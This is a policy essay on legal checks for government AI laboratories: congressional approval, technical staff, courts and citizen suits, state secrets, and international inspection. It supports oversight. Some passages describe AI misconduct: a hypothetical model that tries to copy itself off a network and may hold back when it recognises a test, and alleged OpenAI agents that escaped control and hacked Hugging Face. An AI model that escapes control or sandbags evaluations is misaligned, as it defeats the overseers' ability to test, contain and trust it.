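In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, proposes requiring the government to get Congress's approval before it begins its riskiest uses of AI. Congress would first pass a law listing "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The law would forbid the government to use AI for these purposes by default, with exceptions for narrow systems. The president could then send Congress a detailed proposal for a particular system, including its test results, safeguards and permitted users. The government could use the system only if Congress passed a law allowing it.

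O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power over senior appointments. Government employees sometimes refuse improper orders, but an obedient AI system might do the work of a whole department without refusing any. Congress should therefore examine the system as carefully as it would the person in charge. Employees who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

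The bill Bush vetoed in 2008 shows the main advantage of a rule like O'Keefe's. Congress needed two-thirds of both houses to restrain the CIA over his objection. Under such a rule, Bush would have needed a majority in both houses before the interrogations could start, and he could not have vetoed a refusal.

Secret legal opinions could weaken the rule. Senator Ron Wyden, writing in the same volume as Rockefeller, blamed the CIA's programme partly on secret interpretations of the law that went well beyond its plain meaning. An administration could rely on a secret opinion that a new system was not a Protected Use Case. The Justice Department, which would have to prosecute any violation, might have written that opinion. Congress could require the government to send every such opinion to the intelligence committees before acting on it.

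A committee as keen on AGI as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was on nuclear power might also approve whatever the laboratory wanted. Congress could even exempt a project from the safety rules in a clause that few members had read, much as it exempted the Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act.

The proposal's exemption for testing and development leaves a larger gap for an AGI laboratory. O'Keefe has a good reason for the exemption, since Congress cannot judge a system that nobody has been allowed to build. He is also mainly concerned with governments abusing AI against their citizens. But a model can do harm before anyone deploys it, as Hastings-Woodhouse argued in the case for early checkpoints, and a laboratory could use a model for research for months while calling the work development. Congress would need to add some of the laboratory's own activities to the list, such as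 letting a model help design its successor. It could hardly vote on every training run, so it might approve a yearly plan and leave individual checkpoints to a licensing regulator.

### Staff who could read a safety case

To support the earlier safety case for letting a model write code on internal networks, the laboratory might tell a committee that the model tried to copy itself elsewhere 200 times and failed every time. This result could be falsely reassuring, because the testers may have given the model poor tools, the model may have recognised the test and held back, or the network it attacked may have been better protected than the one it will work on. A legislator would be unlikely to think of these possibilities, and a lawyer on the staff might not either.

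The committee would need people who have tested frontier models, security engineers who could check the laboratory's network against its written description, and researchers who can read training logs. These staff would need permission to repeat some of the tests inside the laboratory, because a written safety case can omit the attempts that went badly. The nuclear committee managed with about 20 staff, and a similar number might be enough for a single laboratory if they worked on nothing else. The Senate's team took more than three years to work through the CIA's files, whereas a safety case might need an answer within weeks.

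Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, whom the Brennan Center for Justice cites, warns that Congress is falling behind the executive branch in its ability to keep up with technology. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. O'Keefe proposes a new office with cleared experts and secure computers. It would have majority and minority staff, so that each party has advisers it trusts, along with shared, nonpartisan staff. Separate advisers would help if the parties disagreed about the laboratory, but not if both were determined to win a race to AGI. Some of the nonpartisan staff could be assigned to argue against each safety case.

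Even excellent staff could not help if the president could brief only eight congressional leaders. Congress could require that a cleared technical adviser from each party attend any restricted briefing about the laboratory, take notes and see the underlying test results.

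## Courts and citizen suits against secret government sites

A court can order an agency to obey the law even when the president and most of Congress would let it keep breaking the law. Federal judges hold office for life, so a president cannot dismiss them as he can now dismiss most regulators. But judges cannot open investigations and must wait for someone to bring a case. Many environmental laws let private parties do this through citizen suits, which enforce public law against violators, including government agencies where the law allows it. Citizen suits forced a nuclear weapons plant to obey hazardous waste law in the 1980s, but failed against a secret Air Force base in the 1990s.

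### What a plaintiff needs

To enforce a safety rule against a US government agency, a plaintiff first needs a law that binds the agency. Outsiders usually can't sue over a voluntary promise or an internal guideline. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste, is much more useful because it applies to federal facilities "in the same manner, and to the same extent" as to anyone else.

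Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, a suit against the United States also requires the government's consent, which only Congress can give, by waiving the immunity in a statute. Courts resolve doubts about a waiver in the government's favour. The Administrative Procedure Act contains a broad waiver for people who want a court order rather than money, but it does not cover choices that a statute leaves to an agency's discretion, and fines require a separate waiver.

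A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The injury must have happened already or be imminent. Wanting agencies to obey the law is not enough, so the plaintiff has to be someone directly affected, such as a person who fishes in a river below a leaking plant.

Secrecy can make standing impossible to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared that the NSA was intercepting their calls could not sue, because they could not show that interception was happening or about to happen. A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked an order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, could then show that the NSA had its records, and an appeals court let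 it sue.

A plaintiff with standing still needs evidence, much of which the agency may hold and refuse to release. Even after proving a breach, the plaintiff must persuade the judge to grant a remedy that changes what the agency does.

### Two million pounds of mercury

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes components for nuclear weapons. In May 1983 the Energy Department admitted that the plant had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), sued the department.

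The department replied that RCRA did not apply to its weapons plants, because a clause in that law protected activities under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It also argued that RCRA would force it to reveal classified information. The Department of Justice took a narrower view, which would have left most of RCRA in force. In an opinion that mentions the lawsuit, it thought the plants might be exempt from particular requirements, such as any that conflicted with the secrecy of nuclear data or prevented authorised work.

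In April 1984, about seven months after the suit was filed, a federal judge ruled in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* that the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant had to obey the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA). RCRA exempted activities covered by the Atomic Energy Act only where the two laws conflicted, and the judge found no conflict over ordinary chemical waste.

The plaintiffs did not need secret information to win, because the department had already admitted the pollution and the dispute was about what a published statute meant. They also did not need to close the plant, which kept making weapons parts while the department sought its permits.

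The ruling had effects well beyond Tennessee. A 1987 federal rule gave the EPA and the states control of non-radioactive hazardous chemicals at all the department's sites, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities Now Subject to RCRA*. The department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept control of radioactive material. The Sierra Club brought a citizen suit over the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, *Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 1991). At Oak Ridge, the department, the EPA and Tennessee eventually signed a clean-up agreement, the *Federal Facility Agreement for the Oak Ridge Reservation* (1992).

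### Whether a state can fine a federal agency

Ohio sued the Energy Department over a uranium-processing plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, seeking fines for past violations of RCRA and the Clean Water Act. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* that the department did not have to pay those fines, even though it had a duty to obey both laws.

The Court distinguished coercive fines from punitive ones. A coercive fine, such as $10,000 for every day that an agency defies a court order, stops as soon as the agency obeys. A punitive fine penalizes a past violation, such as a leak the year before. The Court held that Congress had not clearly waived immunity from punitive fines in either law. An agency could therefore break the rules without being fined until a judge ordered it to stop.

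Congress responded within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 amended RCRA to allow both punitive and coercive fines against federal agencies, and it confirmed that the EPA can issue orders to them. Without a waiver of this kind, New Mexico could not have imposed its penalty on the department over Los Alamos. But Congress left the Clean Water Act unchanged, so federal agencies remain immune from punitive fines under it. A legislature that wants an AGI laboratory to be subject to fines would have to expressly allow them in every law that applies to the laboratory.

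Sovereign immunity does not protect individual officials from prosecution. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian managers at the Army's chemical weapons research centre in Aberdeen, Maryland, of hazardous waste crimes, and an appeals court rejected their argument that sovereign immunity covered them. The 1992 Act exempts federal employees from civil fines for what they do in the course of their duties, but not from criminal penalties. The threat of a criminal record might well worry an AGI laboratory's managers more than a fine on their department, although the Justice Department would have to decide to prosecute.

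### The burning drums at Area 51

In 1994 former workers at an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, brought two citizen suits under RCRA. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential*, they alleged that employees routinely burned hazardous chemicals in open 55-gallon drums and that the exposure had killed Robert Frost and Walter Kasza. Frost's widow, Helen, and other plaintiffs sued the Air Force. Stella Kasza and others sued the EPA for failing to inspect the base.

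The Air Force withheld almost all the information Frost requested. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, the US government's right to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. Under *United States v. Reynolds*, a Supreme Court case from 1953, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, the plaintiff cannot have the evidence, however much the plaintiff needs it.

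The Ninth Circuit, ruling on both suits in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), explained what can happen next. Usually the judge removes the secret evidence and the plaintiff continues without it. If the missing evidence would have given the defendant a valid defence, the judge may rule for the defendant. If the very subject of the lawsuit is a state secret, the judge must dismiss it, even if the plaintiff has other evidence.

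Widnall claimed the privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force relied on the "mosaic" theory, which holds that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. For instance, a foreign analyst who learned which solvents a base burned might work out what coatings it was testing on its aircraft. The Air Force therefore would not confirm in court that the base had any hazardous waste, although it had given the EPA an inventory. The judges read classified statements in private, agreed that the subject of Frost's suit was secret, and dismissed the case without deciding whether the burning had happened.

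Having a judge read the files privately gives some protection against abuse. In *Reynolds*, three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. But even a judge who reads the files hears only the government's explanation of why releasing them would be dangerous, and few judges would risk wrongly rejecting it.

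Kasza's suit against the EPA achieved more. After she filed it, the EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, and the two agencies signed an agreement covering future inspections and inventories. Nevada officials with the right clearances could read the report. The trial judge then ruled that RCRA required the EPA to publish the report unless the president granted an exemption, which the Act allows when this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". President Clinton signed an exemption on 29 September 1995.

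The exemption allowed the base to withhold classified information about its waste handling, but the base still had to follow the waste rules. Each exemption lasts a year, and the White House (2002) was still renewing it seven years later. The Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The lawsuits brought inspectors into one of the country's most secret bases, but the workers never learned what the inspectors found.

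The same team of Justice Department lawyers defended both the Air Force, which was accused of breaking the law, and the EPA, which was supposed to be investigating it. The judges refused the plaintiffs' request to disqualify the lawyers.

The state secrets privilege can cover information that has already been publicly reported. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government block testimony about a CIA prison in Poland from the two psychologists who had designed the agency's interrogations. Abu Zubaydah, a CIA prisoner, wanted the testimony for a Polish investigation. Journalists and a European court had already described the prison, but the American government had never confirmed its location.

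An AGI laboratory could make a mosaic argument about almost any safety record. A rival who knew how many times a model had failed to escape from a test network, for example, would learn something about how capable the model was and how the laboratory tested it.

### Asking a judge to stop the Navy

Even if a plaintiff proves a breach, the judge may let the work continue, especially if the military is doing it.

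For years the Navy trained pilots by bombing targets on Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, and some of the bombs fell into the sea. A trial judge found that this broke the Clean Water Act because the Navy had no discharge permit. He told the Navy to apply for one but let the training go on. The appeals court ordered the Navy to stop until it had the permit. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge by eight votes to one, according to the legal archive Oyez.

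The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge "is not mechanically obligated to grant an injunction for every violation of law". An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. The bombs had not polluted the water, and Congress had provided fines and criminal penalties as other ways to enforce the Act. The Court distinguished the Tellico Dam case, in which only an injunction could have saved the fish. Judges may still order an immediate halt if they think it is needed to secure prompt compliance.

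In 1984 Judge Barbara Crabb ordered a halt to a Navy radio system in Wisconsin, built to reach submerged submarines, until the Navy had studied newer evidence on its health effects. She thought the case was closer to Tellico than to Vieques, because the environmental law in question offered no other remedy. An appeals court reversed her the same year.

*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) concerned the Navy's use of sonar that could injure whales during training off southern California. A lower court had restricted the exercises, and the Navy objected to two of the court's conditions, which the law review note *Winter v. NRDC* (2009) describes. One required the Navy to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the other required it to reduce the sonar's power when sound would travel further than usual.

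In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court removed two restrictions that lower courts had placed on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales. To get an injunction before trial, a plaintiff must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The majority thought that even near-certain harm to the whales would not outweigh the Navy's need for realistic training. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and David Souter dissented. According to the Court's summary of the case, they would have let a very strong legal claim make up for less certain harm.

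This test would make it hard for anyone to stop a dangerous training run in court. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, most people would find that intolerable, but a judge could conclude that harm was unlikely and refuse the injunction. The government would also argue that every week's delay helped a rival country. The plaintiff would have some good replies. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) said that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", and a judge might weigh a risk to millions of people quite differently from a risk to whales. An escaped model might also be impossible to recapture, so the comparison with Tellico is fair. Still, the plaintiff would need a judge to overrule the president's national security advisers on the basis of a disputed forecast.

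### A court that could read the files

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears classified surveillance cases, so it does not have the evidence problem that defeated Helen Frost. The chief justice selects its members from among ordinary federal judges. In May 2006 the court authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, bringing part of President Bush's secret programme under judicial supervision. Because most of the records belonged to people not suspected of anything, the court allowed analysts to search the archive only with phone numbers for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism.

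The NSA broke this rule from the beginning. In mid-January 2009 the government notified the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that an automated "alert list" had been comparing unapproved numbers with the incoming records, and the agency shut it down on 24 January, according to the U.S. government's *Report of the United States* (2009). Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the court's *Order* (2009) that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, had met the standard. The NSA had been telling the court since August 2006 that all the foreign numbers on the list met it.

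The NSA explained that some staff had thought the rule applied only to "archived" data, not to newly arrived records. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The agency also admitted that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system, which may be more worrying. Thirty-one analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers in April 2008 without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but two analysts later ran searches with another 280 unapproved numbers.

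On 2 March, about six weeks after the first notice, Walton barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's approval in each case. If lives were in imminent danger, analysts could search first and tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. He let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly sworn that it was vital. He also ordered the government to test its technical fixes, show that they worked and justify the programme's value. He noted that the programme had led to only three new preliminary FBI investigations in nearly three years.

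The order was well designed because it let the NSA keep its archive but barred normal use until the agency had satisfied the judge. The NSA therefore had no reason to fight as hard as Europol did over erasing its data. Walton could impose such terms because the court was a kind of licensing body. The NSA needed its permission to run the programme and had to keep coming back to renew it.

The court restored normal searches in September 2009. That month the NSA reported several more cases of mishandled data (Homan and Kincaid 2014). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Walton summoned officials from the NSA and the Justice Department to a hearing on 28 September, then let the programme continue.

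The court had two large weaknesses. It depended on the NSA to report its own breaches, and for more than two years the reports were wrong. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) notes that the court also heard only from the government. This is normal when a judge considers a search warrant, but less suitable for a programme that covers most of the population. Nobody was there to argue that the whole programme was unlawful. When the ACLU made that argument in an ordinary court, the appeals judges agreed in 2015 that the statute had never authorised the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection that year and told the secret court to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raise new or important legal questions, unless it finds this inappropriate.

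The public did not learn of Walton's order until September 2013, four and a half years after he issued it, when the government released it in response to a lawsuit by the ACLU and another campaign group. The ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013) gives the release date.

### California against OpenAI

An AI company is much easier to sue than a federal agency. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which about 700 of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed.

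Bonta sued without a special AI safety law, relying on California's general ban on unfair business practices and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the fines would total only $400,000. A judge could count violations differently, but the other orders would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the fines.

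The state could also subpoena evidence. In response, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that it handed over little else. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published detailed reports, was cooperating with the state, and faced a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No judge has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether nuisance law covers them.

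If a federal laboratory had run the same tests, Bonta would probably have had no case. According to SCOTUSblog, the federal government is immune from state law, including liability rules, on federal property unless Congress waives the immunity. Congress has waived it for hazardous waste but not for rogue AI agents. A secret laboratory would also have no customers to mislead, and it could refuse a state's subpoena.

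Hiring a contractor to run the laboratory would help the state government only a little. Washington state passed a law that made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, the former plutonium site, to win compensation for illness. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Washington* (2022) because states may not single out federal contractors for worse treatment, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*. A general law that applied equally to OpenAI and the government's contractor would have a better chance, but the contractor would argue that it had only followed federal instructions.

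### Who else could sue a federal AGI laboratory

No US statute yet sets a safety duty for a federal laboratory that trains frontier models, so a plaintiff would have nothing to enforce. Even if Congress passed one, most people would lack standing, because the worst harm from an AGI laboratory is a future risk that everyone shares, and courts usually leave such complaints to elected representatives.

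A plaintiff can sometimes sue over a harm that many others share. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change because the state was already losing coastline to rising seas. Someone who fears that a model will escape cannot show a comparable loss before it does.

A company that the laboratory's models had hacked would have standing, as Hugging Face would. It could also seek compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers negligence by federal employees. But the Act excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government would argue that how closely to monitor a model is such a decision. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), which concerned a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that this exclusion does not protect officials who ignore a specific, mandatory rule. A precise safety statute could therefore also make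 compensation easier to win. But if a suit has to wait for a victim, the first serious accident may be the one the rules were supposed to prevent.

The laboratory's staff might have standing if a breach put them in danger, and they would be the most likely to know about it. People living nearby could sue over the data centre's waste or air pollution. A judge might then delay construction, but would not rule on whether the model was safe.

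### What a statute would have to say

Congress could remove many of these obstacles in the law that creates the laboratory. It would have to write precise duties, such as a ban on giving a model internet access before a regulator has approved its safety case. A judge can easily tell whether the laboratory has broken that rule. A duty to "take reasonable care" would leave the laboratory's managers plenty of room to argue, and judges would tend to defer to them. The duties should bind every federal agency and contractor, so that they would still apply wherever the project moved.

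The statute would also need an explicit waiver of sovereign immunity covering injunctions and both coercive and punitive fines, like the one Congress added to RCRA in 1992. If Congress wanted states to enforce their own AI laws against the laboratory, it would have to state that explicitly too.

Congress cannot abolish the standing requirement, which comes from the Constitution, but it can create rights whose loss counts as an injury. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information about political spending that they believed a statute entitled them to see. A right to an unclassified summary of each safety case might work the same way. The suit could force the laboratory to publish the summary but not to stop training. More recent rulings are also stricter about what harm the missing information must cause.

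To override the state secrets privilege, a provision on secret evidence would have to mention it by name. Frost argued that RCRA's presidential exemption had replaced the privilege, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because Congress had not addressed the question directly. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court similarly held that a procedure for judges to review secret surveillance evidence had left the privilege intact. Even a clear statute might not fully override the privilege, since the government could argue that part of it comes from the president's constitutional powers.

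To avoid the result in *Winter*, Congress could require judges to stop an unlicensed activity once a plaintiff proves the breach, without weighing the harm of stopping it. The laboratory could keep the model's weights in secure storage in the meantime. The president would almost certainly insist on the power to grant exemptions. The law could limit each exemption to one named model, one requirement and a few months, and require the president to give the intelligence committees written reasons. A one-year exemption, like those at Groom Lake, would be long enough to train and use several models.

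Ordinary courts would struggle with such cases, so Congress could create a specialised court with secure premises, technical advisers and automatic access to the laboratory's files. Its judges, like those of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, should come from the regular federal courts, because their life tenure would protect them from dismissal.

The court would also need a permanent lawyer whose job is to oppose the laboratory. This lawyer should have a technical staff, see everything the laboratory gives the judges, and be able to demand more. In the surveillance court, outside lawyers take part only when a judge appoints them, and they have no right of their own to appeal. Giving them that right may be difficult, because a lawyer without an injured client has no obvious standing.

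Congress could partly avoid the difficulty by making the laboratory ask the court for permission, as the NSA had to. The laboratory might, for example, have to apply every 90 days to keep running models above a certain capability. The opposing lawyer could then respond to each application with evidence from inspectors or whistleblowers, without having to start a lawsuit. If the judge was not satisfied, the permission would expire.

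Judges should only have to decide whether the laboratory has kept to its safety conditions. A regulator with its own researchers could set those conditions and decide whether a model is safe. Walton did not need to know how to design a database to see that the NSA's explanation was implausible. Limiting judges to this question would also make the Supreme Court less likely to object that they were doing a regulator's work.

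A small secret court may come to trust too much the government lawyers who appear before it every week. The surveillance court renewed the phone records programme for years on a reading of the law that other judges later rejected. Congress could reduce this risk by rotating the judges, sending appeals to an ordinary appeals court, and requiring the court to publish its rulings, with secrets redacted, within a few months.

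## International inspectors at state weapons facilities

Regulators, inspectors general, legislators and judges belong to the state whose laboratory they would have to restrain. International inspectors work for organisations that many countries control together, so the country they inspect cannot appoint or dismiss them on its own. But they can enter only the places that country has agreed to open, and they cannot punish it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, inspects a single site in the United States. Chemical weapons inspectors had much more access and spent years inside US Army plants.

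### What a foreign inspector gains and gives up

A powerful country can still force out the head of an international inspectorate, but it needs other countries' votes. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the member states voted him out during his second term. A president can dismiss a nuclear regulator without such a vote. Countries can also reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

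A bigger weakness is that inspectors need the state's consent. In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret nuclear reactor. The agency repeatedly asked Syria for full cooperation but did not get it while Bashar al-Assad was in power, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), an annual review of nuclear disarmament. A new government offered access to the site in June 2025, almost 18 years after the bombing.

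A country can also withdraw its consent. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors left and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. A September agreement on resuming inspections lasted about ten weeks. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed activity at two enrichment sites but could not confirm its purpose without entering them, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

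When inspectors find a violation, governments decide what to do about it. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 because Britain, France and Germany triggered them. The United States and China can each veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council, so neither would have much to fear there from a report about its own AGI laboratory.

Governments also worry, with some reason, that inspectors will spy on them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Spying would do even more damage at an AGI laboratory than at a missile factory, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, not just information about how to build it.

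### One American site out of about 300

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, the inspections, measurements and records that track nuclear material. It exempts the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All five later volunteered some of their civilian sites for safeguards because other countries complained that the treaty was unfair. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the United States wanted to show that safeguards would not put other countries' nuclear plants at an economic disadvantage.

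The US government draws up a list of eligible sites, and the IAEA chooses from it. NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* explains that federal agencies first keep sites with "direct national security significance" off the list. Congress then reviews the list before the IAEA receives it. The government can remove a site later.

The list contains nearly 300 sites. Since 1980 the IAEA has selected only about 20 of them for inspection, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. It had carried out more than 700 inspections at these sites by about 2016 (*IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*), but by 2024 only one American site was still under safeguards. The IAEA normally announces visits in advance, and the government may shield anything it considers sensitive.

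American secrecy only partly explains the low number. The IAEA has a limited budget, and it would learn little by checking whether a country with thousands of warheads had diverted fuel from a power station. It tends to choose American sites that trade internationally or where it can practise methods for use elsewhere. In 2024 the other four countries had nine sites under safeguards between them: three each in France and Britain, two in China and one in Russia. The IAEA concluded that the material had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow, but that conclusion covers only the selected sites.

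The one American site is a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The building once housed a reactor that supported the weapons programme and shut down in 1992, according to Savannah River Site's *K Area Complex*. *Quantitative Nuclear Materials Management for Surplus Plutonium* (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, 2024) reports that the United States has declared at least 61.9 tonnes of its plutonium surplus to military needs. The government wants the IAEA to monitor the disposal of this plutonium, and therefore let inspectors into a former weapons building to check material it no longer wanted for weapons. Under a similar agreement on AI, it might let inspectors examine its retired models but not the one in training.

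The Additional Protocol, a nuclear inspection agreement, gives the IAEA wider access, but the U.S. Code states that the United States will not allow any inspection under it of places or activities with direct national security significance. An AGI laboratory would almost certainly count as significant to national security, so a voluntary agreement on the same terms would probably leave out the laboratory that most needed inspecting.

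### Inside the Army's destruction plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, holds great powers to the same rules as other members. Every member must declare its chemical weapons and destroy them under OPCW inspection. The United States declared more than 27,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Whenever an American destruction plant was running, inspectors stayed on site around the clock. They checked the type and number of weapons going in, followed the process with cameras and instruments, and confirmed that the plant had destroyed the contents. For years, monitoring destruction at American, Russian and other plants took up most of the OPCW's inspection effort. The US Army destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023.

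These inspections show that a powerful state will let foreigners work inside its military sites for years. But the Army was getting rid of obsolete weapons and had few secrets left to protect in them. Inspectors would find it much harder to get the same access to a laboratory whose government was counting on its next model.

The Army also finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years late. The Chemical Weapons Convention originally required members to destroy their stocks by 2007 and allowed one extension, to 29 April 2012. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) reports that an American official suggested a working group on what to do if members missed the final deadline. By that deadline, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock, and Russia was further behind.

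Neither country suffered a serious penalty. In late 2011 the members had voted to let the late countries continue if they submitted detailed plans, reported their progress and accepted visits from other members. Only Iran voted against. The leniency was probably wise, since people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado had objected to burning the weapons, and finding another method took time. Sanctions for lateness might have pushed the Army to cut corners. But the episode suggests that a great power can miss a treaty deadline by more than a decade if other members believe it is making an honest effort.

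### The inspection nobody has requested

The OPCW's most powerful tool is the challenge inspection. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in that country, declared or not, and the country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

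Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had plenty of occasions to request a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for one. In April 2018, a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent.

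The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Challenge Inspection and Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the lack of requests for challenge inspections showed that ordinary diplomacy was working. Members may instead be reluctant to request them because they might have to reveal how they learned of the site, the inspectors might find nothing, and the accused country might demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but it weakens each time a member makes a serious accusation without requesting an inspection.

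The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 also lets the president deny a request to inspect any American site if the inspection might threaten national security. Refusing a challenge inspection would break the treaty, but no president has had to decide whether to do so. If Congress passed a similar law for an AI agreement, the president could keep inspectors out of the government's own laboratory, and other countries would reasonably claim the same right.

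The procedure would need changes for AI. A country may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them into the site. Clearing out a nerve agent plant in that time is difficult and leaves chemical traces, but a laboratory could delete or move a model much faster. The country may also cover equipment and log off its computers to protect its secrets. This is a sensible compromise when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but at an AGI laboratory they would need to see what the computers were doing.

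### Counting things and judging safety

Both organisations mainly verify quantities and compliance with prohibitions. IAEA safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, according to DTIRP, a US defence programme that prepares sites for inspection. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country might need for a first bomb. An IAEA inspector at Savannah River could therefore correctly report that all the plutonium was there even if the fire alarms were broken. The Energy Department and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversee fire safety at the site.

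The IAEA's statute, reproduced in IAEA (2026), lists adopting safety standards and applying safeguards as separate functions. But countries are mostly free to decide how far to follow the safety standards, and the agency's safety experts usually visit by invitation. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment while they destroy their weapons, but lets each country set its own safety standards. At the American plants, state regulators issued the hazardous waste permits and the CDC reviewed the protection of workers and neighbours.

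Governments have good reasons to split the work this way. Two hostile countries can agree on how to weigh plutonium, but whether a plant is safe enough is a matter of judgement, and a rival has a motive to abuse that judgement. Chinese and American inspectors could each find fault with all of the other country's safety cases, because every rejection would slow a rival down. Domestic regulators may be too lenient with their own government's laboratory, but a rival's inspectors would probably be too harsh.

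An AI agreement could leave safety decisions to each country's own licensing regulator and use international inspectors to check facts. They could check, for example, that the laboratory had declared all its chips, that it had run the tests in its safety case, and that the model now in use was the one the regulator had approved. The regulator would find it harder to ignore a false declaration because a foreign government would also know about it. But the inspectors could not object if the regulator approved a dangerous model based on accurate information.

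### What inspectors could check at an AI laboratory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how the United States and China might check each other's compliance when governments are heavily involved in AI development. It discusses three tasks: locating AI chips, making sure known chips are not used for a forbidden training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine.

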